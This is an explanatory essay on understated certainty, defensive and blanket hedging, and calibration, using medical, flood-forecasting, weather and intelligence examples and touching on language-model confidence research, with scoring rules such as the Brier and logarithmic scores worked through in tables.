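# Understated certainty and defensive hedging as failures of candor

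## What hedging, calibration and candor mean

Understated certainty means expressing less confidence than the speaker has, or than the evidence supports. It occurs in scientific assessments, intelligence reports, medical letters and, lately, the answers of AI systems. For example, a dermatologist who is 90% sure that a mole is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, might write to the patient, "It is possible that the mole is a melanoma." The sentence is true, but the patient, who must decide whether to put off a month abroad for a biopsy, is unlikely to read it as a 90% chance. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) pooled six studies in which lay people put a number on "possible". The average answer was 43%, and the averages in individual studies ranged from 37% to 62%.

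The dermatologist could have used a more accurate phrase. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, compares the official scales institutions use to match words to probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, uses "very likely" for a chance of 90% or more. NATO's intelligence doctrine uses "highly likely" for anything above 90%. "Possible" appears on neither scale. Lay readers in the review by Andreadis and colleagues took "very likely" to mean 84% on average, so with that phrase the patient would have underestimated the chance by about six percentage points, instead of 47 with "possible".

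### Belief, statement and track record

The dermatologist's *credence* is how probable she privately thinks the claim is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and here it is 0.9, or 90%. This number describes her knowledge rather than anything random in the mole, which either is a melanoma or is not. Her *stated confidence* is the probability or strength of belief that her words or numbers convey. A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens her commitment to the claim, such as "possibly", "I think" or "cannot exclude".

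Montaigne, whom Teigen quotes, loved hedging phrases because they "moderate the temerity of our propositions". Linguists treat hedges as an ordinary part of language. Without them, a speaker could only assert something or keep quiet. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, take from Bruce Fraser the view that a competent speaker needs hedges to show how far she commits herself to a statement.

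*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. It can only be judged over many cases. If the dermatologist writes "90%" in a hundred letters and about ninety of the moles prove to be melanomas, she is well calibrated at that level. If only seventy do, she is *overconfident*. If she writes "60%" in a hundred letters and ninety of the moles prove to be melanomas, she is *underconfident*. She is also underconfident if she writes "30%" about moles that prove malignant one time in twenty, though this can look like alarmism. In both cases of underconfidence, her stated probability is closer to 50% than the outcomes warrant.

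Overconfidence is better known than underconfidence, and Teigen notes that studies of people's numerical estimates regularly find it. But Tetlock and Mellers write in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on how to hold intelligence analysts to account, that people tend to be overconfident where they know little and underconfident where they know a lot. It therefore makes sense to look for underconfidence in experts speaking about their own field.

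Well-calibrated estimates can still be useless. Suppose that one in five of the moles that reach the clinic is a melanoma, and that the dermatologist writes "20%" in every letter without looking. Her estimates are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone tell which moles are melanomas. They lack *discrimination*, the power to separate what turns out true from what turns out false. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, make the same point about language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. They note that a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling its good answers from its bad ones.

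### Three gaps

If the evidence from the mole supports a probability of 90% and the patient comes away believing it is about 45%, the difference could have arisen at any of three points between the evidence and the patient's understanding.

A gap between evidence and belief is a fault of judgment. Suppose a mole's shape and color justify 90% confidence that it is cancerous, but the dermatologist raised a false alarm last month and is now so wary of another that she puts the chance at 45%. She writes that cancer is "possible", which accurately reports what she believes.

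Another is the gap between what she believes and what she says, which is a fault of sincerity. She is 90% sure but chooses a word she would ordinarily use for 45%, perhaps because she would be blamed for a wrong "very likely" but not for a wrong "possible."

The remaining gap is between the statement and what the listener understands, and it is a fault of communication. She is 90% sure it is melanoma but writes "possible melanoma" because the surgeon in her clinic understands that phrase to mean "operate this week". Her colleagues read it correctly, but the patient doesn't know the clinic uses the phrase that way.

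| Fault | Evidence supports | She believes | She means by "possible" | The patient understands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 90% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Sincerity | 90% | 90% | 45% | 45% |
| Communication | 90% | 90% | 90% | 45% |

The letter and the harm to the patient are the same in every row, but the remedies differ. Better training might improve the doctor's judgment, and a shared scale of words and numbers might make her communication clearer. Neither would do much to change what she writes if she already knows that "possible" is too weak.

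Outsiders find it hard to tell judgment from sincerity. Tetlock and Mellers observe that pressure to justify their work can change what analysts say they think, or how they actually think, and a reader can't tell which from the finished reports alone. A record of good calibration doesn't settle the question either. Suppose a dermatologist is 95% confident where the evidence warrants 70%, but always writes "70%" out of caution. Her reports will be very well calibrated because her caution cancels out her overconfidence, yet she will never have written what she thinks. Conversely, a doctor can be badly calibrated and entirely sincere.

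Yona and colleagues ask language models for "faithful uncertainty", meaning that the doubt a model expresses should match its internal state, whether or not that state matches the facts. When a model is wrong but confident, and expresses that confidence, they call the result an honest mistake. The appendix to *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) distinguishes this "faithful calibration" from ordinary calibration, which compares confidence with the facts.

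Measuring it requires a stand-in for the model's credence. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) use consistency. They sample many answers to the same question, calculate how often those answers do not contradict the claim, and compare that rate with how decisively the model worded the claim. Consistency is an imperfect proxy, since a model that has learned a popular error will repeat it every time. For the dermatologist, the nearest equivalent to this test would be to ask her in private, with nothing at stake.

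The communication gap is the best documented of the three. Reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggest that each person interprets a word such as "likely" fairly consistently over time, but that interpretations differ widely between people. One reader may take "likely" to mean at least 50%, and another at least 75%. Some studies dispute the finding that individuals are consistent. A single reader also often has a range in mind. When Terranova and colleagues asked ten people for lower and upper bounds on the confidence behind English hedged answers, the bounds differed by an average of 23 percentage points.

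These misreadings tend toward the middle of the scale. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Union's food safety agency, reports that readers of the IPCC's verbal terms underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones, and that giving them the table of official meanings helps only slightly. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, found the same pattern at the ends of the American intelligence community's scale, where participants gave "almost certainly" a lower probability than the guideline does and "almost no chance" a higher one. Readers already take strong language to mean less than intended, so an expert who also softens her words risks seeming even less certain than she is.

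Both the public and the forecasters who issue warnings can stray from the official meaning. European avalanche services grade danger on a five-level scale, and according to their guidance, danger rises exponentially from one level to the next. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked Scottish users for the chance that a person crossing a steep slope would set off an avalanche at each level. The average answers rose in nearly even steps: 9%, 24%, 46%, 66% and 84%. Scotland's professional forecasters did not interpret the scale as exponential either.

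Listeners sometimes correct for understated certainty. Teigen reports that doctors may call a tumor "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and keep "probably" for cases in which they are quite certain. Patients often recognize the understatement and assume the doctor is more certain than the words suggest. When they adjust correctly, they end up near the truth, but patients who take the doctor literally do not.

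### Honest, defensive and blanket hedges

An *honest hedge* weakens a claim by about as much as the speaker doubts it. A dermatologist who is 70% confident in a diagnosis reports it accurately by saying, "This is probably a melanoma, though I have seen harmless moles that look like it." An honest hedge can also show where the doubt comes from. Yona and colleagues want models to distinguish an ambiguous question ("It depends on what you meant") from a fact they cannot retrieve ("I do not recall"), because the person asking can clear up the ambiguity but has to look elsewhere for the fact.

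*Defensive hedging* is hedging to avoid blame rather than to express doubt. For example, a dermatologist who is 90% sure that a patient has melanoma might write, "Melanoma cannot be ruled out." This protects her whatever the biopsy finds, because she has warned of cancer without claiming that it is there. The vagueness is useful to a writer worried about blame, although Teigen relays a judgment that "it cannot be ruled out" is among the phrases too indeterminate to be useful.

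Her wording alone does not show a lack of candor, since the same sentence would be an honest hedge from a colleague whose credence is 5%. Some understatement is neither an honest hedge nor defensive, as when a doctor says "possibly" only to spare a frightened patient. According to politeness theory, as Teigen summarizes it, cautious phrasing both keeps the hearer from taking offense and protects the speaker from blame. A doctor might not know which of these aims motivated her.

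*Blanket hedging* attaches the same hedge to strong and weak claims alike, so the hedge carries no information. The clinic would be doing this if it ended every letter with "Please note that this assessment may be wrong." The sentence is true each time, but the patient with a near-certain melanoma and the patient with a freckle read identical words, and neither learns anything about his own case. Yona and colleagues stress that a model's uniform hedging may match its overall error rate and still give no information about any particular answer. Eikema and colleagues use a measure that gives 1 when wording tracks confidence perfectly, 0 when it exactly reverses it, and 0.5 when the two are unrelated.

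A reader can identify a defensive hedge in a single doctor's letter about a mole, but only with some knowledge of what the doctor believed. Blanket hedging becomes visible when the reader compares letters about very different moles, even without knowing what the doctor thought of any of them. A clinic's lawyers can cause both at once.

### Not lying, not misleading, and candor

At a minimum, an honest speaker does not lie, that is, does not assert what she believes to be false. The dermatologist meets this standard because she believes that melanoma is possible and says so.

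It is harder not to mislead. A speaker misleads when she uses words, even true ones, to give the listener a belief she thinks is false. Whether the dermatologist misleads her patient depends on how she expects him to interpret "possible". If she knows that patients tend to take it to mean less than an even chance, and counts on that, she has misled him with a true sentence. If she expects him to recognize the understatement and correct for it, she has not misled him, although she may have misjudged him.

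*Candor* also requires telling listeners what one believes that bears on their decision, as strongly as one believes it. Silence can therefore be a failure of candor. Suppose the dermatologist's letter had read only "I recommend a biopsy; please call to arrange one." That would not be a lie and might not mislead anyone, but it would leave out the 90%, which a patient about to leave for a month would want to know. Candor covers only what bears on the decision, so she need not report her credence about every other mole on his back. It also doesn't require her to be right. The doctor who has lost her nerve, believes 45% and plainly says so is candid but mistaken.

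Developers of AI systems now use similar language. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2026 revision places truthfulness about what a model "knows, does and is uncertain about" under honesty and transparency, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Yona and colleagues likewise call faithful uncertainty a form of honesty. Taken literally, both positions count against a model that feigns doubt as well as one that feigns knowledge. But when Yona and colleagues explain the idea, the vice they name is false confidence.

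A dermatologist who is 45% sure that a lesion is a melanoma, but writes "this is almost certainly a melanoma" to hurry the patient into surgery, claims more than she believes. If she is 90% sure and writes "possible", she may mislead the patient about her opinion just as much in the other direction, even though what she wrote follows from what she believes. If overstating confidence is dishonest, is understating it equally dishonest?

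## How fear of blame distorts stated confidence

Whether understatement is dishonest depends partly on why people do it, and a common explanation is fear of blame. An expert who expects more blame for one kind of mistake than for another has a reason to misstate her confidence. A short calculation shows how far what she says can differ from what she believes.

### The blame threshold

Suppose a river forecaster must decide whether to warn a town of a flood that she believes has probability p. If she warns the town and no flood comes, the town blames her by an amount F for the false alarm. If she doesn't warn it and the flood comes, the town blames her by an amount M for the miss. Nobody blames her when she is right.

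A warning turns out to be a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so the blame she can expect from warning is (1 − p)F. The blame she can expect from silence is pM. Warning is therefore the safer course for her when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which works out as

p > F/(F + M).

Suppose the town resents a false alarm four times as much as a miss, so that F = 4 and M = 1. A forecaster who wants to minimize blame will then warn only if she thinks the probability of a flood is above 4/5, or 0.8. If she is 70% sure of a flood, the expected blame is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for a warning and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for silence, so she says nothing about a flood she thinks will probably happen. Reversing the penalties lowers the threshold to 0.2 without changing what she knows about the river, and a 30% belief is then enough to make her warn of a flood she thinks probably won't happen.

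Fields differ in whether they penalize a missed danger or a false alarm more heavily. Doctors worry about malpractice suits over a missed disease, while the scientists who warned in 1992 of severe ozone loss over the Arctic drew criticism for a false alarm.

It can be reasonable for a forecaster to have a threshold for issuing warnings. If sandbags are cheap and floods are ruinous, residents would want a warning at well below 50%. As long as the town's blame is proportional to the harm, a forecaster who tries to avoid blame will warn exactly when residents would want her to. Her warnings stop matching what residents want when blame is out of proportion to harm, for instance because people who evacuated for nothing complain loudly, while people who were flooded blame the weather. Even when the threshold is well placed, residents learn only whether her credence is above or below it. A hospital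 with patients to move and a farmer with one tractor need to know the probability she assigns, because they have different thresholds for acting.

### Ways of saying less, or more, than one believes

Most experts can state a probability instead of just choosing whether to warn. If the forecaster does this, her blame is likely to depend on how far her number was from what happened, counting a flood as 1 and no flood as 0. If blame rises with the square of that error, she minimizes her expected blame by stating exactly what she believes, which is why researchers score forecasts with a squared-error rule called the Brier score. If blame rises with the cube of the error instead, confident mistakes bring much more blame than timid ones. The stated probability s that minimizes her expected blame then satisfies s/(1 − s) = √(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability she believes. She would state 75%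 when she believes 90%, and 25% when she believes 10%, so she is underconfident in both cases.

Experts hedge when they are blamed much more for being wrong and sure than for being wrong and unsure. Blame for being wrong is not enough by itself. If blame were simply proportional to the error, an expert would minimize her expected blame by claiming 100% certainty about anything she thought more likely than not.

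Blame can also push a statement towards the error that people resent less. Where people blame a missed threat more than a false alarm, a forecaster who believes the risk is 30% may say 50%, which looks cautious but overstates the danger. The forecaster can then argue that inflating the probability was reasonable because underestimating an enemy is so much worse than overestimating him. Tetlock and Mellers call this excuse the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defense. But a listener who already accounts for the severity of the threat will now count it twice.

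The remaining way to escape blame is to use wording too vague to be proved wrong. The threshold model, still with F = 4 and M = 1, can include a third option, "flooding is possible", which draws 0.4 units of blame for unhelpfulness whatever the river does. This option carries less expected blame than silence once p exceeds 0.4, and less than a warning until p reaches 0.9. The forecaster will therefore use the same phrase for every credence between 40% and 90%.

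Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, think that American intelligence agencies have good reason to hedge, since critics hold them responsible for events that nobody could have predicted. Their invented but "not atypical" forecast says that North Korea will quite likely continue its threats, but that the succession raises the possibility of sharp policy shifts "in either a confrontational or conciliatory direction". Its author could claim to have foreseen a nuclear strike, economic reform, or no change at all. Another invented forecast says that China will break up into regional fiefdoms, but only if its leaders manage badly and global growth stalls for a long time, and it doesn't define either condition.

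Agencies give other reasons for avoiding numbers. The one Tetlock and Mellers take seriously is that events such as the Soviet collapse are unique, so there is no table of similar cases, and a 90% forecast that fails does not show that the forecaster was wrong. They reply that many forecasts about quite different events can still show how well calibrated an analyst is.

### Wet bias in rain forecasts

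Rain forecasts are a good test of whether forecasters shade their numbers, because forecasters state probabilities every day and the outcome is known by evening. Meteorologists call an inflated chance of rain *wet bias*. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) collected about 169,000 forecasts that The Weather Channel posted online for 42 places in the United States over 14 months. When it gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. Its same-day forecasts averaged 23.2%, against an actual frequency of 18.0%, and from April to September the gap widened to 8.6 percentage points. Forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, and the error was concentrated at low probabilities, when people decide to leave their umbrellas at home.

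Like the dermatologist who writes "30%" about moles that are rarely malignant, the forecasters sounded alarmist but were underconfident.

In a 2012 magazine article excerpted by Curry (2012) in *The weatherman is not a moron*, the journalist Nate Silver attributed The Weather Channel's bias toward forecasting rain to fear of blame. He wrote that people forgive a forecast of rain when the day turns out fine, but curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the company, told him that if the forecasts had no bias, "we'd probably be in trouble".

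Bickel and Kim, who had worked with Rose to understand the company's procedures, suspected the software. Forecasters changed a verbal description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than entering probabilities, and an algorithm then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying figures that would fit the new words. Anything up to 29% counted as dry, so the tool appears to have treated all the low probabilities as nearly equivalent. Their data pose another problem for Silver's explanation. Staff rarely edited forecasts for more than six days ahead, yet the eight-day forecasts overstated rain by 5.2 points on average, exactly as much as the same-day ones, though the seven-day forecasts leaned slightly dry. Rose's remark is decent evidence that the company had a commercial reason to tolerate a wet bias, but weaker evidence that fear of complaints created one.

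By the time Silver wrote, the average wet bias had largely disappeared. In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) checked almost 13 million forecasts from three providers between 2008 and 2010. The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts overstated the chance of precipitation by an average of 3.2 percentage points in the cooler half of the year and 0.6 in the warmer half. Across all lead times, its forecasts now slightly understated that chance on average.

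The company kept one older habit, which was to deliberately avoid saying 50%, because it believed that viewers would take the figure for ignorance. According to another passage of Silver's article, reproduced in Sharp's *tut tut tut looks like rain* (2012), it used to round up to 60% or down to 40%. Bickel and colleagues point out that a 50% chance is a strong statement because it is more than twice the usual frequency of rain.

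### Accountability ping-pong

Whether an intelligence agency is blamed more for missed threats or for false alarms can change with the latest scandal. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, critics accused the American agencies of drawing too few connections between pieces of evidence, and after the Iraq weapons estimate they accused them of drawing too many. Tetlock and Mellers call this *accountability ping-pong*. An agency attacked for a miss lowers its threshold for warnings and gets a reputation for false alarms. It then raises the threshold again to repair that reputation, which makes another miss more likely.

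They analyze the cycle with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell cases apart from the willingness to raise an alarm. In an invented example, analysts score 200 authoritarian regimes for signs of collapse, and half of the regimes will collapse. The scores of the two groups form bell curves whose centers lie one standard deviation apart. An agency that warns only about regimes scoring above the average for the group that will collapse catches 50 of the 100 collapses and raises 16 false alarms. After an outcry over the collapses it missed, the agency starts to warn about every regime above the average for the stable group. It now catches 84 collapses and raises 50 false alarms, but its total number of errors, counting both misses and false alarms, is still 66.

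It is no better at telling which regimes will collapse, but the meaning of its warnings has changed. Under the strict policy, about 76% of the regimes it warned about collapsed, and under the lenient one about 63%. A minister who reads the same word in both years cannot know this unless someone tells him the threshold moved.

Tetlock and Mellers think blame from both sides does further harm in the longer term, because an agency learns to hide its track record when a clear one gives critics more to attack. They propose that agencies state numerical probabilities and score them by a rule that penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. Elected officials could then decide openly how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Tetlock and Mellers doubt that politicians would welcome the job, since few would admit to accepting any chance of missing a radiological attack on an American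 city, even though refusing to accept any misses means accepting unlimited false alarms. They also concede that nobody knows how much accuracy the present system wastes.

### What experiments on accountability found

Having to answer to other people can improve judgment as well as make people defensive, so the experiments do not support leaving experts alone as the remedy. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed a large literature to work out when accountability reduces cognitive biases, when it has no effect on them and when it makes them worse. Among the studies that Tetlock and Mellers cite, some found that accountability improved the calibration of people's probability estimates and made them take contrary evidence more seriously. Others found that it made people keep investing in failing courses of action, or avoid risk and ambiguity more or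 less indiscriminately.

Tetlock told Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps only when people know before they decide that they will have to answer for the decision, respect the audience, do not know its views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said. They then cannot take the easier options of telling the audience what it wants to hear or justifying a position already taken, so the best way to prepare is to look for flaws in their own reasoning.

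Professionals seldom work under such conditions. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress the most accurate information, but it could also lead them to stress what was acceptable to the people they answered to.

Researchers also disagree about what people should have to answer for. Under *process accountability* they must justify how they reached a judgment, and under *outcome accountability* they are judged only on the result. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that laboratory studies mostly favor process accountability, which produced better-calibrated probabilities, among other benefits. The usual explanation is that people feel safe if they can defend their method, whereas pressure for results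 adds stress without guidance.

Patil and colleagues doubt that this result carries over to real organizations. Participants in the laboratory had to think because they usually did not know which methods their evaluators favored, whereas employees generally know and can follow the approved procedure whether or not it works. The experimenters also tended to give the process group a respectful interview and the outcome group only a bonus, so courtesy may explain part of the difference between the groups.

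A much longer experiment, reported by Chang, Atanasov and colleagues in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, had the opposite result. It used a ten-month forecasting tournament, held in 2014 and 2015 and sponsored by a research agency of the American intelligence community. The 1,850 participants put probabilities on up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. The researchers trained them and randomly assigned them to three groups. They scored the outcome group on accuracy alone. They scored the process group on working habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, and on how useful other forecasters found their written reasoning. They scored the hybrid group on both accuracy and process.

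On the Brier scale used there, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst score. The averaged forecasts of the outcome group scored 0.28, those of the hybrid group 0.30 and those of the process group 0.33, and the outcome group's lead over the process group grew over the season. The difference was smaller for individual forecasters, about 0.02. But the process group wrote more persuasive explanations, which led readers to revise their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group.

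Chang and colleagues also report a score of 0.41 for forecasters with no accountability. They recruited that group separately, through press coverage, and did not assign people to it at random, so the larger gap between it and the other groups deserves less weight than the differences among the three regimes.

Being held accountable for outcomes in the tournament was very different from being blamed in a scandal. The tournament covered more than a hundred questions, so one unlucky forecast did little damage, and its squared-error score penalized errors in either direction equally. Forecasters did best by stating the probability they actually believed, and they were unlikely to lose their jobs over a wrong forecast. The result suggests that experts can be held accountable for outcomes without resorting to defensive hedging, as long as the scoring is fair. It does not show that the outcome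 group hedged less, because a Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number.

### Where the blame account falls short

Some caution has nothing to do with fear. The analytic standards that the American intelligence community adopted in 2007, which Tetlock and Mellers reproduce, require analysts to caveat their judgments properly. An analyst who has absorbed that rule may add a caveat because she thinks good work contains caveats, rather than to protect herself. A scientist may similarly hold back a claim until the evidence meets her field's usual standard. Such caution may still leave the reader as badly informed as hedging out of fear would.

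Underconfidence can also be an ordinary error of judgment. If confidence grows less with knowledge than it should, as Tetlock and Mellers note, experts could be underconfident on the subjects they know best even when no one blames them for anything.

Fear of how an audience will react can also make people sound more certain than they are. In April 1997 the US National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet in Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the levees could hold back 52. The errors in its past flood forecasts implied about a 35% chance that the water would top the levees, but the service publicized the 49-foot prediction without the uncertainty. The river reached 54 feet and damaged or destroyed more than three quarters of the city's homes. According to Silver's account, as Curry excerpts it, the forecasters later told researchers that they had feared the public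 would lose confidence in the forecast if they admitted doubt.

A weakness of the theory is that its threshold formula can fit almost any bias if researchers choose the penalties afterwards. They could explain forecasts that overstate the chance of rain by assuming that viewers hate surprise rain, and forecasts that understate it by assuming that viewers hate canceling picnics. To test the theory, researchers would need to measure the penalties separately from the forecasts, then see whether statements shift when the penalties change but the evidence does not.

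## Measuring underconfidence and its cost to the listener

To detect underconfidence, a researcher needs a long series of forecasts, preferably numerical, and a record of each outcome, because calibration shows only over many cases.

### The calibration curve

Researchers usually display such a record as a *calibration curve*. They group the forecasts by stated probability, work out how often the events in each group happened, and plot that frequency against the stated probability. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, every point lies on the diagonal. An underconfident forecaster's points lie above the diagonal where she stated more than 50% and below it where she stated less. Her curve is shaped like a stretched S, flatter at both ends and steep in the middle.

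A forecaster whose blame rises with the cube of her error would produce such a curve, because she does best to state 75% when she believes 90%. If her private beliefs are well calibrated and she always shades them in this way, her record will look like this:

| She states | Floods follow |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 69% |
| 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% |

Some researchers use "underconfident" for a different fault. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, apply it to language models that assign biological hypotheses too low a probability of being true, which puts the calibration curve above the diagonal on both sides of 50%. If underconfidence instead means staying too close to 50%, a model that assigns 10% to hypotheses that hold up 30% of the time is overconfident, because it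 overstates the probability that they are false.

Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, warn that small changes in how a researcher groups the forecasts can also drastically change the shape of a curve. When they evaluated thunderstorm forecasts for the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, they let an algorithm choose the groups under the rule that the observed frequency may never fall as the stated probability rises.

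### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score of one forecast is (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who says 75% scores 0.0625 if the flood comes and 0.5625 if it doesn't. Her score for a whole record is the average, which runs from 0 for perfect foresight to 1 for complete certainty that is always wrong. (Chang and colleagues used a version that is twice as large.)

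Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, which scored Canadian intelligence forecasts, split this average into parts:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error.

*Variance* is b(1 − b), where b is the share of all the events that happened. It depends on the events, not the forecaster, and is largest when half of them happen. To calculate the other two parts, the researcher again groups the forecasts by stated probability. *Discrimination* is the average of (bₖ − b)², where bₖ is the share of events that happened in a forecast's group, so it is large when that share varies widely between groups. *Calibration error* is the average of (fₖ − bₖ)², where fₖ is the probability stated for the group.

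Suppose three forecasters cover the same 80 storms, 48 of which cause floods. The candid forecaster says 90% before 50 of the storms, and 45 of those cause floods. She says 10% before the other 30, and 3 of those do. The timid forecaster knows as much as she does but says 75% instead of 90% and 25% instead of 10%. The blanket hedger says 60% before every storm.

| Forecaster | Variance | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
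|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Timid | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.1125 |
| Blanket hedger | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

The blanket hedger is as well calibrated as the candid forecaster and better calibrated than the timid one. But his forecasts don't help a resident tell one storm from another, and his Brier score is more than twice as bad as the timid forecaster's.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several measures of a language model's confidence. The model's stated confidence and a measure of consensus in its behavior had statistically indistinguishable calibration errors of about 0.04. But the consensus measure had more than twice the discrimination, although the two measures did not cover exactly the same questions.

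Because calibration error squares each gap, it doesn't show whether a forecaster was too timid or too bold. Mandel and Barnes therefore also calculate a *signed confidence index*. They subtract the observed frequency from the stated probability for forecasts above 50%, and do the reverse for forecasts below 50%. They then average the results. A negative index means underconfidence, and a positive index means overconfidence. The timid forecaster's index is −0.15, since she is 15 percentage points too close to 50% in both of her groups. An index of zero is less informative, because the blanket hedger scores zero and so would a forecaster who was ten points too timid half the time and ten points too bold the other half.

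### Which error costs more

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to floods that happen 90% of the time, and a colleague gives a 90% chance to floods that happen 60% of the time. Both are off by 30 percentage points, in opposite directions. Over many forecasts, each error raises the Brier score by the square of that gap, 0.3² = 0.09.

The *logarithmic score* treats them differently. It penalizes a forecaster by −ln(q), where q is the probability she gave to what actually happened. Like the Brier score, it is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster can expect her best score by stating what she believes. If events with a true probability p are stated at q, the average extra penalty is

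p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For the understatement this comes to about 0.23, and for the overstatement about 0.31. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, translate the penalty into money. In their example, a gambler bets at even odds and divides all her money between "flood" and "no flood" according to the forecast. Her fortune falls about 20% per round behind that of a gambler who knows the true probability if she trusts the understated 60%, and about 27% if she trusts the overstated 90%.

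For most listeners, who are not gamblers of this kind, the cost of an error depends on their options. Suppose a resident can pay C to avoid a flood loss of 100. If she takes the forecast at face value, she will pay whenever the stated percentage chance of a flood is higher than C.

Suppose C is 70. If the true chance is 90%, she should pay the 70, because doing nothing costs her 90 on average. But she hears "60%" and does nothing, so the understatement costs her 20 on average. If the true chance is 60%, she should take the risk, which costs her 60 on average. But she hears "90%" and pays the 70, so the overstatement costs her 10 on average.

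If protection costs 85, the order reverses. The understatement now costs her only 5, because doing nothing is nearly as good as paying for protection. The overstatement costs her 25, because she spends 85 to avoid an average loss of 60.

| Price of protection | Cost of understating (90% stated as 60%) | Cost of overstating (60% stated as 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 10 |
| 75 | 15 | 15 |
| 85 | 5 | 25 |

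Neither error costs her anything if the price of protection is below 60 or above 90, because she would make the same choice with either number. If residents' prices are spread evenly between 0 and 100, each error costs them 4.5 on average. This is why the Brier score treats the two errors alike. As Loveday and colleagues explain, it gives equal weight to every probability at which a listener might decide to act, while the logarithmic score gives much more weight to those near 0 and 100%. Overstatement does the most harm to residents whose price is just below 90, whom the logarithmic score counts heavily.

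The same holds for low probabilities. A forecaster who says 10% when the true probability is 40% does the most harm to people who would act once the risk reached 15%. So neither error is worse in general, because overconfidence tends to do more harm when listeners' thresholds for acting are close to 0 or 100%, and underconfidence when they are nearer the middle.

Mandel and Barnes think that in intelligence work overconfidence will usually do more harm than underconfidence. They may be right about threats such as a surprise attack, where a cheap precaution is worth taking even if the attack is unlikely. The argument is weaker for a minister choosing between two expensive policies, who may need to know whether the chance of an outcome is 60% or 90%.

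### Hedges that a listener can undo

A resident who knows the forecaster's habits need not take her numbers at face value. Mandel and Barnes used a standard formula to correct stated probabilities:

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ).

Here f is the stated probability, t is the corrected one, and a sets the strength of the correction. The formula moves probabilities away from 50% if a is greater than 1 and towards 50% if a is less than 1. With a = 2, a stated 75% becomes 0.5625/(0.5625 + 0.0625) = 0.9, or 90%. This value of a exactly reverses the shading of the forecaster who fears blame that rises with the cube of her error. The Canadian forecasts were best calibrated with a = 2.2.

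Applied to the 80 storms, the formula turns the timid forecaster's 75% and 25% into 90% and 10%, and her Brier score improves from 0.1125 to 0.09, the same as the candid forecaster's. It cannot improve the blanket hedger's score, because any formula turns all his 60% forecasts into some other single number, and 60% was already the best single number.

The timid forecaster still says different things when she believes different things. Her hedging moves her stated probabilities closer together but keeps them in order, so a listener who knows the habit can work out what she believes. Even a much worse habit can be decodable. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) notes that in a task of telling two kinds of blood cell apart, someone who got every cell wrong with complete confidence would have the highest possible discrimination. A colleague who knew this could get the right answer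 by believing the opposite of whatever that person said.

A listener can't infer a speaker's confidence from a blanket hedge, because the speaker uses the same hedge at many levels of confidence. If a forecaster says "flooding is possible" whenever she thinks the chance is between 40% and 90%, the listener can learn at best how often floods follow that phrase.

Weather forecasts contain a partial example. In 2022 and 2023, according to Loveday and colleagues, Australian forecasters covering most of the tropics in summer raised the forecast chance of a thunderstorm to at least 30% wherever the chance of rain was above 34%. This made a thunderstorm icon appear in the public forecast. Apart from some smoothing afterwards, places with a 5% chance and a 28% chance would both show 30%, so readers could not tell them apart.

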